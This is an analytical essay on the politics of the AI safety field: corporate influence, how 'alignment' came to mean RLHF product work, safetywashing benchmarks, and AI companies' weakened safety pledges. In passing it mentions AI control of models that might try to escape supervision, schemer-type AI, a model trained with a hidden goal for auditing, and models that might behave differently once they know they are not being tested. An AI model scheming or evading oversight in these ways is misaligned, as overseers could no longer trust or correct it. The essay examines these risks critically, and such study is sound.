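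A neighbouring field has already had this argument about FAccT, a leading academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft compared industry's role in the conference with the conflicts of interest that arise in medicine when companies fund the evaluation of their own products. They were particularly worried about the research that people close to the industry never do. Their comparison gives a good reason to look for such gaps, but a study could also be missing because it was expensive or nobody thought of it.

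Status can steer research even when no company is involved. A commenter under *What just happened?* gave the example of AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of models that might be trying to escape supervision. The nonprofit Redwood Research took it up for reasons specific to its position. The commenter thought that junior researchers copied the work without fully understanding those reasons, and that many of them wasted their time to some extent. On this account, they wanted a leader to follow, but the people they admired didn't want to lead. Short training programmes and small grants made this worse, because people had to start building something in their first week.

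### No credit for restraint

It is hard to get credit for deciding not to do something harmful, because other people usually can't see the decision. The researcher from ACS, the small Prague group that kept quiet about its ideas for making language models more capable, concluded from the experience that when a group withholds such an idea, another group eventually publishes it and gets the credit. He thought that if ACS had published its ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and better known.

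Ngo gives a similar example. As he understands it, a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, more than a year before it became mainstream. She didn't publicise it widely because she worried about speeding up AI. Many readers will have learned of her restraint only because Ngo mentioned it.

Commenters looked for a way for a group to show that it had held back an idea. One suggested that the group write the idea down and publish a hash of the document, a short code that doesn't reveal the contents. When someone else announced the idea, the group could release the document, and anyone could check that it matched the code. Another commenter had considered doing this for his own ideas but gave up, because proving that he had a good version of an idea would have meant writing it up properly and perhaps running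 experiments, which is a lot of work for something he didn't intend to use. A third pointed out that having an idea is usually a small part of making it work.

Blaming people for harm may be easier than rewarding them for avoiding it, since anyone can claim to have held back. One participant proposed estimating how much particular projects had sped up the race between companies and counting that against the people responsible. Such estimates would be very rough, but they would be about events that actually happened.

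The ACS researcher's second argument was that even the critics get attention partly because they once worked at AI labs. Daniel Kokotajlo is famous for his integrity because he gave up a fortune to criticise OpenAI. If he had had even better judgement, he might never have joined, and then hardly anyone would have heard of him. The researcher added that Ngo also owes part of his audience, and part of the money that lets him write freely, to his years at DeepMind and OpenAI.

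Ngo agreed that this should make people more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommends. He still expects groups that give credit for restraint to achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. He also pointed out that an outsider with something important to say could have had an audience years ago, but then named Ben Hoffman as a counterexample. Hoffman made many of the same criticisms early, and the wider community has barely noticed him.

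ACS attracted funding despite its restraint. Another commenter estimated that it had received around $2 million over the years, and the researcher said its funding had increased in 2026 and it was growing reasonably fast. He didn't think this changed his argument, and he is probably right, because the funders were presumably paying for the research ACS did publish.

If people mostly listen to critics who have worked at an AI company, an ambitious critic has a reason to work at one first. Some will leave better informed, as Kokotajlo did. Ngo thinks that he and Kokotajlo learned to deal with people who act in bad faith, but that most alignment researchers at OpenAI got worse at it. This incentive would also give the companies influence over their opposition, because they would employ many of its future leaders while those people were still forming their opinions.

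### Geeks, mops and sociopaths

David Chapman's essay *Geeks, MOPs, and sociopaths in subculture evolution* (2015) offers a more cynical theory of how status changes a group. Chapman, an American writer with a background in AI research, was describing subcultures in general, such as music scenes. First, a few creators make something new with the help of devoted fans, and he calls both groups geeks. Mops, or members of the public, then join because they enjoy the scene, but they contribute little. Once there are enough mops to make the scene worth exploiting, sociopaths arrive. Chapman uses the word loosely for people who want the money and status and are good at imitating the creators. They take over, water down what the creators made to reach a larger audience, and move on when it stops being fashionable.

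Parts of this fit AI safety. The field began with a few obsessive writers and grew quickly once it offered salaries and fellowships. Ngo writes that Yudkowsky lost funding and prestige to newcomers, and another commenter doubts that today's average MATS fellow knows the main arguments about existential risk.

The theory is less accurate about who gained power. In Chapman's account, the exploiters arrive late and from outside. But Shane Legg read LessWrong in its early days and gave talks about the dangers of advanced AI before he co-founded DeepMind, and Paul Christiano had written about alignment for years before he joined OpenAI. Both were geeks in Chapman's terms, and the companies they helped build became the field's main source of money and prestige. Nor have all the early writers lost their influence, since Yudkowsky now helps choose grants.

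The word "sociopath" also makes the theory too easy to confirm, because critics can apply it to anyone who ended up powerful. Ngo prefers a scheme from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who sorts AI systems into saints (which mean well), sycophants (which seek approval) and schemers (which pursue hidden aims). He applies these types to people, as points on a spectrum, and puts his past self nearer the middle than either end. If most people who went along with the companies were sycophants, keeping out a few schemers would not have helped much.

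The ACS researcher went further. He thinks that status and money usually change what people believe rather than tempt them to act against their beliefs, and that clever people are not protected, because they produce better excuses. Few people would knowingly help to kill everyone for money, but many can come to think that a well-paid job is harmless or even helpful. An alignment researcher who disagreed about how inevitable this is said he had trained himself to treat the pull of conventional status as a trap, but he also thought that most people have to learn this through bad experience.

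This explanation fits the evidence better than Chapman's because it doesn't assume that anyone acted in bad faith. But if someone takes a job at Anthropic and sincerely believes it will help, proponents of either explanation can always call that belief an excuse. Testing this explanation would require recording people's views before they got a job offer and comparing them with the views of similar people who never got one.

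### The charge of respectability

Status may also affect what people say to outsiders. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Gabriel Alfour (2026) accused much of the field of avoiding the subject of extinction in order to look respectable. He devised the lobbying strategy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against developing superintelligence. The spectre is his name for a process that nobody directs, which keeps offering people a reason to do something other than warn the public. A worried investor can put money into Anthropic, a worried engineer can join a safety team or a group that tests models, and a worried policy expert can join a think tank that rarely mentions extinction. He accepts that each choice is defensible, but thinks that together they delayed the warning by ten years.

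Before ControlAI adopted its strategy, experts told Alfour that extinction was too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming extreme. ControlAI went ahead anyway, and in little more than a year it briefed over 150 British lawmakers, 112 of whom supported its campaign. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates, one on extinction risk from AI and one on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

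A sceptical reader counted only 35 members of the House of Commons, which has 650 seats, among the 112 politicians. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish assemblies. He searched for what five of the MPs had said about AI, and found that only Ben Lake had spoken about superintelligence. He didn't think 35 was many, because 33 MPs had supported a motion of 3 February about the harms of chatbots. He quoted the statement under *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*. It mentions extinction, but its only request is that Britain keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI. Lake's speech relied heavily on experiments by Apollo, the sort of testing group that Alfour considers a distraction.

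The signatures ControlAI collected are good evidence that the experts were wrong, if they meant that politicians would refuse to listen. The director of CeSIA, which does similar work in France, found the signatures impressive. But they can't show that blunt warnings achieve more than testing models or lobbying quietly for better rules. Another commenter distinguished between getting politicians to sign a vague statement, which ControlAI has done, and getting them to pass a law that stops people from making a lot of money.

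Alfour's moral argument is that people who go into AI policy because they fear extinction are being dishonest if they don't make that fear abundantly clear, whether or not doing so works. He applies this to Britain's AI Security Institute, which he says leaves extinction out of its report on AI trends.

Money also affected what his own group talked about. He says ControlAI began with short campaigns to get its funding started. These covered extinction and many other subjects, including deepfakes, and the group could focus on extinction only after raising more money. Habryka called the deepfake campaign misleading and guessed that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading.

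However, people can hesitate for reasons unrelated to friends at AI companies. One reader found the arguments for an AI catastrophe quite solid but was troubled that so many people think them absurd. He also disliked the control over computers, and perhaps over private life, that governments might need to stop AI. Alfour makes little allowance for such reasons. He asks readers whose first instinct is to object to consider why they thought of those objections first, which treats disagreement as a symptom of the problem he describes. A fairer test would compare what organisations tell politicians with what their staff write on the forums, and check whether the gap is wider at organisations with ties to AI companies.

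### How critics fare

LessWrong's audio feed of curated and popular posts included Alfour's essay the day after he published it. Ngo's attack on alignment researchers drew a long reply from the head of Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI whose work people can't easily check. The team leader disagreed with much of it but listed points on which a more detailed argument might lead them to change careers. When Christiano announced his appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board, a reply linking to Ngo's essay earned 132 points.

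In 2026, critics of the companies can get plenty of attention on the forums. Hoffman and Shimi got a much colder reception before ChatGPT, so the change may be due more to events than to the voting rules. Alfour and Ngo were also already known in the community, since Alfour speaks for a campaign group and Ngo used to work at OpenAI.

Ngo thinks LessWrong still rewards good writing whoever it comes from. He cites an experiment by Duncan Sabien, an established writer there, who posted under the pseudonym Conor Moreton and still found readers. That is mildly encouraging, but an unknown critic of Anthropic may lack Sabien's knowledge of what LessWrong's readers like.

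Comparing the karma that company staff and their critics earn would be more informative, but the raw totals could mislead. Posts about the community's own quarrels tend to attract votes from everyone, while few people feel able to judge a technical paper, so critics could earn more karma even if most regulars disliked their posts. Karma also inflates as voters gain voting power, which favours recent posts, and most of the harsh criticism is recent. A fair comparison would need posts on similar subjects, from the same months, by authors who started with similar karma. Even then, the totals wouldn't show whether company employees vote down criticism of their employers. The sites' administrators could check that without naming anyone, by counting employees' strong votes on posts that criticise the companies and on posts that defend them.

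## How the words alignment and safety changed meaning

A critic can have a large audience and still fail to make her point if the words she needs have changed meaning. In the early 2010s, people who worked on alignment were mostly trying to figure out how anyone could control a machine much smarter than its makers. Ten years later, many people with "alignment" in their job titles, including some who had been in the field the whole time, were training chatbots to give better answers.

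Richard Ngo traces this change in *What just happened?*. He concludes that "alignment research" no longer refers to work that is reliably good for the world, and that "AI safety" is mainly useful as the name of a social group. He writes as a convert, as he did when he wrote about his own silence at OpenAI, but much of this history concerns published papers that anyone can check.

### From distant machines to chatbots

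In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI said its researchers asked what people would be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. The work was largely mathematical, and no company could have sold the results.

Paul Christiano was more practical. He thought developers might reach human-level AI by scaling up existing methods, without learning anything new about the nature of intelligence. In that case, researchers could immediately start working on how to align it. He joined OpenAI and, according to Filan (2021), eventually ran its language model alignment team.

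By 2018 he and two others had each proposed a method of scalable oversight, the supervision of AI whose work people can't easily check. In Christiano's version, many copies of a trusted AI system help a person with a task, a new system learns to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats. Geoffrey Irving wanted two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, wanted AI assistants to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. All three plans needed models that could learn from human judgements, and most of their engineering work went into the technique for that, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

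### How RLHF works

A language model fresh from its first training only continues text. If someone asks it for a soup recipe, it may reply with a list of other people's requests for soup recipes. Developers typically use RLHF to turn it into an assistant in four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model gives several answers to each new request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
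3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every answer a score.
4. They adjust the first model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty if it drifts too far from where it started.

In the usual version, the reward model calculates the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the predicted chance that people choose A is about 82 per cent. When they choose B instead, training moves the scores closer together.

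The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A model optimized too hard for high scores will find answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. Even a perfect reward model would learn only what people approve of when they read an answer, and people can approve of a confident, flattering mistake. This matters most when the model has more knowledge than the person judging it, which is the situation alignment researchers originally worried about.

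### Safety research or a better product

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF to follow instructions. It could count as safety research because it did what its users intended more often, which is alignment in the narrow sense. It was also a better product, because OpenAI's raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, and a smaller model costs much less to run. Ngo finds very little in OpenAI's RLHF papers that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done differently.

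ChatGPT grew out of both InstructGPT and WebGPT, a project to let GPT models browse the internet. One former member of the WebGPT team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo remembers the project's leader, John Schulman, presenting WebGPT as alignment work on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several alignment researchers joined him. A colleague who didn't work on WebGPT recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was obviously not a good one.

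At DeepMind, Irving led work on Sparrow, a 2022 chatbot that the company presented as a way to improve alignment. Its designers gave it 23 rules, such as not making threats, and had people try to trick it into breaking them. This was a sensible safety experiment, but Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said of the work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." According to Ngo, the work was important for Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

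Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), set out to train an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". The company argued that capable language models now existed, so researchers no longer had an excuse for avoiding the alignment problem itself. Ngo replies that Anthropic was inventing an assistant so that there would be something to align, rather than making an existing one safer. That assistant was the predecessor of Claude.

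In a second paper, in 2022, Anthropic applied RLHF to the "helpful" and "harmless" parts. Any company wants a helpful product, and Ngo says the main examples of harm were things like gender bias and calling mentally ill people "crazy". He thinks the word "harmless" allowed political control to be called alignment. This is too dismissive, because companies use much the same training to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon, and it is reasonable to practise on milder cases first. But a model that avoids insults may still be impossible to control if it were far more capable, and calling it "harmless" obscures this.

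Ngo explains the change in what "alignment" meant as a chain of justifications. At first, alignment research meant work on the hard part of alignment. RLHF then counted too, because later work on the hard part would need it. Building larger models counted next, because RLHF needed models worth training. Each step was plausible, and by the end someone could help build GPT-3 and say it was for alignment. As Ngo understands it, Irving supported that scaling but Christiano didn't.

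### The defence of RLHF

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work about two months after ChatGPT came out. He reasoned that the most straightforward hope for aligning AI is to have people judge what a system does and train it to do more of what they approve of. He expected problems, because people often can't foresee an action's consequences and a system might behave well only until it no longer had to. But he thought researchers needed a working version of the method before they could study where it failed.

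Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, made a similar case in his reply to Ngo. If researchers had skipped RLHF and gone straight to Irving's debates, and the debates had seemed to work, nobody would have known whether the debating helped or whether the human ratings alone had produced the result. Testing the simpler method first is ordinary scientific practice, and Ngo's account of the history doesn't really answer this argument.

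Christiano also denied that RLHF had sped up AI very much. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had only trained it to imitate good conversations. He also made a version of the overhang argument, saying that holding RLHF back would have made people underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly. A defender of this argument explained in the comments on Ngo's essay that it concerns how fast AI improves once it is nearly dangerous, rather than when it gets there. If AI reaches that point early, while the world has fewer chips, people may have more months to react.

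Ngo objects that safety researchers used this reasoning to justify speeding up whatever they wanted, whether algorithms, investment or public awareness, until there was almost nothing left to slow AI down later. Marks agrees with Christiano about RLHF but calls the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect". I take his concession seriously because he had good reason to want those arguments to be right.

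Another part of the defence is that safety research needs capable models. In 2019 Dario Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough for people to discuss human values with it and give it feedback. The argument is partly right, because researchers can't test ways of correcting a conversational model on one that can't hold a conversation. But every new model makes possible some safety research that the last one didn't, so the same argument would justify building the next model however dangerous it was.

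Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of that effect to RLHF. He gave little weight to the free and simple chat window, which probably drew in many people who had never tried GPT-3.

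The best experimental evidence is the InstructGPT comparison, but it is less decisive than it looks. Ngo thinks the larger model had already learned by imitation, in which case the result would count strongly against Christiano. But OpenAI's summary of the result mentions only GPT-3. If this was the plain model, the comparison shows that imitation and RLHF together work very well, but not how much RLHF added. InstructGPT was also trained to please the same sort of raters who then judged the results. When the researcher Beth Barnes pointed this out, Ngo said it didn't change his point much. After a reader questioned that, he accepted that it could plausibly reduce the hundredfold figure a lot.

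Another reply under the same post said that Schulman's team would have built RLHF, or something equally good, whatever the alignment researchers did. If so, Christiano deserves less blame for the race, but the case for doing the work early is also weaker, because safety researchers could have studied RLHF once companies had developed it for their own reasons. A critic of Marks made this argument about commercially useful safety work in general, saying that companies will fix the faults customers notice, so people who fear extinction should spend their time on the others. Someone else objected that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough to make the world stop and wait for a solution.

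### What Ngo has taken back

Ngo first wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Readers replied that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months, and one had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, which he had inferred only from Amodei's role as senior author.

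Ngo also learned that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the companies, had praised an early OpenAI paper on using RLHF to summarise text because the researchers had realised that the method would break down under too much optimisation pressure, and had measured by how much. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

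These corrections weaken his argument about people's motives more than his argument about words. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, and that his main complaint is about self-deception. Marks thinks the question of whether it was bad needs an answer, because if the alignment researchers did more good than harm, he has no reason to abandon the strategy he shares with them. Marks notes that today's models mostly don't cause havoc and often reason in text that people can read, and he thinks earlier safety work deserves some of the credit.

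### Measuring safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting work that mainly advances or sells AI as work that makes it safer. A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, gave an example under *What just happened?*. The company guided researchers who were asked about extinction to dismiss the worry as science fiction and to say that its AI would be "safe by design" because a team of experts was building it. The company thus used the existence of its safety team as a reason not to discuss the team's concerns. Middle managers, rather than senior leaders, resisted discussing the risk, and staff could acknowledge it more freely only after months of internal argument.

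In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure safetywashing in the tests that researchers use. They gave each of many models a single capability score that combined its results on ordinary tests of ability. Then they checked whether each safety benchmark, or standard test, ranked the models in much the same order as these scores did.

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability. If a safety benchmark ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the rank correlation is 0.9, and the benchmark has largely measured capability again. A ranking of 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 would give a correlation of only 0.3, so the benchmark must be measuring something else, or perhaps just noise.

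About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested were highly correlated with general capability, according to one of the paper's authors. These included tests of how well a model's answers match human preferences, which is what RLHF trains for. A developer could therefore raise its score on such a test by building a more capable model, then announce progress on safety without having done any separate safety work. Ren and colleagues recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

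A high correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is worthless or that its designers were dishonest. More capable models may really be safer in some respects, for instance because they make fewer careless mistakes. But researchers who want to reduce the danger can leave those problems to ordinary progress and work on the ones it doesn't fix. The figure also describes the tests and models of 2024. A reader reasonably asked the author for results from 2025 and 2026, because models have improved so much that the proportion may now be quite different.

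### What the companies publish and what they leave alone

People outside the companies learn what safety research is partly from the papers that companies publish, which get far more citations than universities' papers. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for every paper on developing safe AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to the topic it fitted best:

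| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback, including RLHF | 31 |
| Interpreting what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Reliability in unusual or hostile conditions | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designs that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately building small misaligned models to study | 1 |
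| Dangers from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 0 |

Fifty of the 80 papers were on human feedback or interpretability. Delaney and colleagues considered what a company gains from each topic. Better feedback makes a product more helpful almost immediately, and they expected companies to prefer RLHF to ideas like debate, which might need years of work. Interpretability impresses the engineers a company wants to hire, though Anthropic wrote most of those papers and may simply care about the subject. Research on power-seeking is less commercially attractive, because the persistence that makes an AI system seek power could also make it good at running a supply chain.

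They identified three topics on which companies had published little or nothing and had no growing incentive to do more: small misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. They thought research on these topics might progress slowly unless governments, universities or donors paid for it. They also warned that companies have a reason to make their own safety tests too easy.

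Published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies study. Companies may keep work on resisting attacks secret so as not to help attackers, and Marks says he publishes less than he used to. One reason is that some of his team's work makes models more valuable, so to release it he would have to fight colleagues who care more about the commercial race. Delaney and colleagues also issued a corrected version after faulty code left out some relevant papers.

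Some of the gaps have since narrowed. In 2025 Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. Google DeepMind's safety plan that year included monitoring that should limit the damage even if a model is misaligned. Companies will evidently work on some topics that do little for sales, but two examples are too few to show whether the overall balance has changed.

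### Learning or co-optation

Changes in the meaning of "alignment" and "safety" can do harm because donors, students and politicians use these words to decide whom to trust. Words can also change meaning for good reasons and without harm. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", and physicists kept the word after they learned to split atoms, but nobody was using it to decide whom to trust.

The meaning of "alignment" also changed partly because researchers learned more about how AI was developing. Christiano expected AI to improve gradually and to come from existing methods, and Ngo thinks events have proved him right on both. Researchers who moved from abstract mathematics to language models were following the evidence about what kind of AI they would have to align.

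The case for co-optation depends on what came after RLHF, which was supposed to lead to methods for supervising AI that people can't check. Ngo says that, to a first approximation, these methods never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research at OpenAI, and neither got far. He is probably too harsh about the field as a whole, but people who justify RLHF as a step towards such methods should expect others to ask what became of them. When a company keeps the name, the staff and the profitable part of a research programme and lets the rest lapse, its critics lose something even if everyone involved is sincere.

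In trying to summarise Ngo's view, Marks described the critics' worry that a recruiter might tell an engineer that any job at an AI company indirectly supports safety research like Marks's, even a job Marks thought was bad for the world. He found this concern reasonable but declined to disown the label, because he prefers writing in public about his own subject to taking part in disputes between groups.

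The older meaning is still in use, since Marks and Ngo argued at length about whether today's methods would still work on far more capable systems, and each understood the other's question. But an outsider who reads only that a company has a large alignment team would not know that this question is open. Ngo advised Marks to avoid the words "safe" and "aligned" altogether and to name the specific properties that might persist in more capable systems. A company that followed this advice would have to say, for example, that its model refused 99 per cent of dangerous requests in testing, and that nobody knew whether it would still refuse if it could tell it was no longer being tested.

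## What the community received in exchange

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine that oil companies and environmentalists belonged to one "fossil fuel community". Exxon and Greenpeace would go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He thought AI safety already worked this way. Two of its biggest teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people worried about AI had helped start all the leading companies. His readers often asked why the community didn't fight the companies instead.

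He took the question seriously but called the case for turning on the companies "pretty slim". He thought a campaign to shame them would mostly hurt those susceptible to shaming, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, he argued, companies less concerned about the danger would take the lead. He asked whether readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, using dates he admitted were made up.

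He also listed what the community got from the alliance. The companies funded safety teams that did good work, and gave those teams access to the latest models. Ordinary AI researchers were neutral or friendly toward the community, but if it openly fought their employers, they might come to see it the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies might also agree to stopgap rules or help to draft regulation, and Demis Hassabis sometimes said he might slow DeepMind down as it neared superintelligence.

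Safety teams and goodwill require little sacrifice from a company, whereas slowing down could make it lose the lead. Alexander's case therefore depends heavily on whether the companies would keep a promise that required a large sacrifice. They have made several such promises since 2023.

### The ledger since 2023

| | Promised | Delivered | Withdrawn or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, July 2023 | A fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far | A team, some research and grants | Reportedly most of the computing power; the team ended in May 2024 |
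| OpenAI's board, November 2023 | Legal authority over the chief executive | A dismissal that lasted five days | The seats of three of the four directors who voted for it |
| Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP), September 2023 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Better protection against misuse; published risk assessments | The promise to stop whatever competitors did, dropped in February 2026 |
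| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Employee-like access for outsiders at Anthropic and OpenAI | Such access for METR at Anthropic; narrower agreements at OpenAI | Any power to stop a model |
| Training pauses, August and September 2026 | Nothing in advance | Weeks without some kinds of training | OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August |

Gamson's grid separates being heard from winning gains. The AI safety community has often been heard, but its gains are harder to count because it aims to lower the risk of catastrophe, which nobody can measure directly. The nearest substitutes are resources for safety research, rules that bind a company even when following them hurts it, and delays in AI development.

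### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI pledged the Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. This was less than it sounded, because if OpenAI's supply grew tenfold in that time, the pledge would equal only 2 per cent of the total by the end. It was still a very large amount by the standards of academic research, and no other company had promised anything comparable.

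OpenAI's Superalignment team published some research and offered $10 million in grants to outsiders before OpenAI dissolved it. The team is the closest match to Gamson's idea of co-optation, because OpenAI gave the community's main concern a name, a famous leader and a computing budget, but reportedly withheld most of that budget. Nobody outside OpenAI could check how much computing power the team received, and the team had no contract to enforce.

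Self-interest explains OpenAI's promise fairly well, because the promise helped it recruit people who worried about AI, though the team's leaders clearly believed in the work. The breach is harder to explain that way. One researcher who defends safety work at AI companies argued that the bad publicity hurt OpenAI more than the promise had ever helped it. A company acting rationally in its own interest would have promised less or kept its promise. He blamed the change on the crisis over OpenAI's board.

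### Five days in November

The directors who fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 had more formal power than anyone in the community had held before. OpenAI's staff had a strong financial reason to resist them, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his firing put the sale in doubt. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back by 22 November. A law firm hired by the new board later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and he regained his board seat in March 2024.

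By Gamson's measures this was a collapse. The community lost most of its seats and won no lasting change in how OpenAI built AI. But it is a poor test of what the community could have achieved, because four directors acted without preparing the staff or the public, and they didn't claim that a particular model was dangerous.

The power of Christiano's safety committee to halt a release comes from OpenAI's legal agreement with California's attorney general more than from anything these directors did.

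### Anthropic's promise to stop

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, in 2023, was the most important concession on paper. It committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and it required stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the idea, welcomed the policy that year in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought such policies made work on safeguards more urgent and made a pause more likely if that work fell behind, but he didn't consider them a substitute for regulation.

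The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on what it calls ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop people from stealing its models or using them to make chemical or biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without a policy very much like this one. The work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave the people responsible a reason to insist on that help.

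Responsible scaling policies also influenced the law. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) observes that a requirement to have such a policy is a substantial part of the most promising AI regulation that has passed or come close to passing. This is a real gain for the community, since METR and Karnofsky developed the idea before any company adopted it. But Karnofsky concedes that no law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

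Meanwhile, Anthropic loosened its own rules. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before it needed them. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that the security standard did not have to cover sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from outsiders tricking a model.

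Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and went much further. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second list alone. It promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one:

1. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
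2. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and a careless rival are both three months away from such a model. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no significant lead and the rival has no strong safeguards. Yet people in AI safety have worried most about this kind of race. Anthropic kept the same position in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

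### Karnofsky's case for cheap safety

Karnofsky led the revision and had spent about a year pushing for it. He says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

In his view, the old policy had begun to work against these aims. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might become capable enough within two years to need protection against the best government hackers. He saw no way to provide that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that a model wasn't dangerous enough to trigger the rule. He doesn't think they made unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also lists this perverse incentive among the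 reasons for the change.

Karnofsky also doubts that one company pausing alone would persuade anyone. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, but nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused amid this uncertainty would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he adds that many competitors don't want to slow down at all and would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal as a better chance to win.

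Karnofsky's alternative is to get as much safety as possible for each unit of "business pain". He models this on a farm animal campaign that Open Philanthropy funded. Activists asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, rather than trying to ban factory farming. Ten protesters could be enough to get a pledge, because the change was cheap and the publicity was bad. Karnofsky guesses that companies have kept about half of these pledges, perhaps more, and calls the campaign the foundation's most successful programme. AI companies could similarly adopt cheap safeguards, which others would copy and governments could then make compulsory.

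The comparison is persuasive for harms that add up. If half the companies keep their word, many hens are better off. But if one uncontrolled AI system could cause a catastrophe, the companies that ignore a safeguard matter more than the ones that adopt it. Karnofsky answers that risk can still fall by degrees, since responsible companies with most of the resources might contain a dangerous system built elsewhere. He agrees that getting the risk very low would take government action.

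On LessWrong, the researcher who discussed Superalignment made a similar argument about bargaining inside a company. The researcher argued that engineers hate release delays but mind much less if a safety team uses 5 per cent of the computing power, which could support a huge amount of research. Someone replied that a safety team that never delays anything may simply be an inexpensive way to protect the company's reputation. Both can be right, because the research may be valuable even though the company gets good publicity from it.

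Karnofsky acknowledges that he isn't neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake through her. The merits of his argument for less demanding measures don't depend on his neutrality, but outsiders have less reason to rely on his judgement that the more demanding ones were impractical.

### The case that Anthropic retreated

Critics mostly object to how Anthropic used the old promise while it was in force. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had told him not to rely on vague assurances about staying behind the frontier of AI. They had said in almost every conversation that the RSP was different and that he should hold the company to it.

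Dustin Moskovitz and a former FTX executive, both connected with early investments in Anthropic, came away from talks with Dario Amodei believing that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had never been an explicit policy. Staff had presented the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as the commitment people could rely on, but Anthropic later weakened it.

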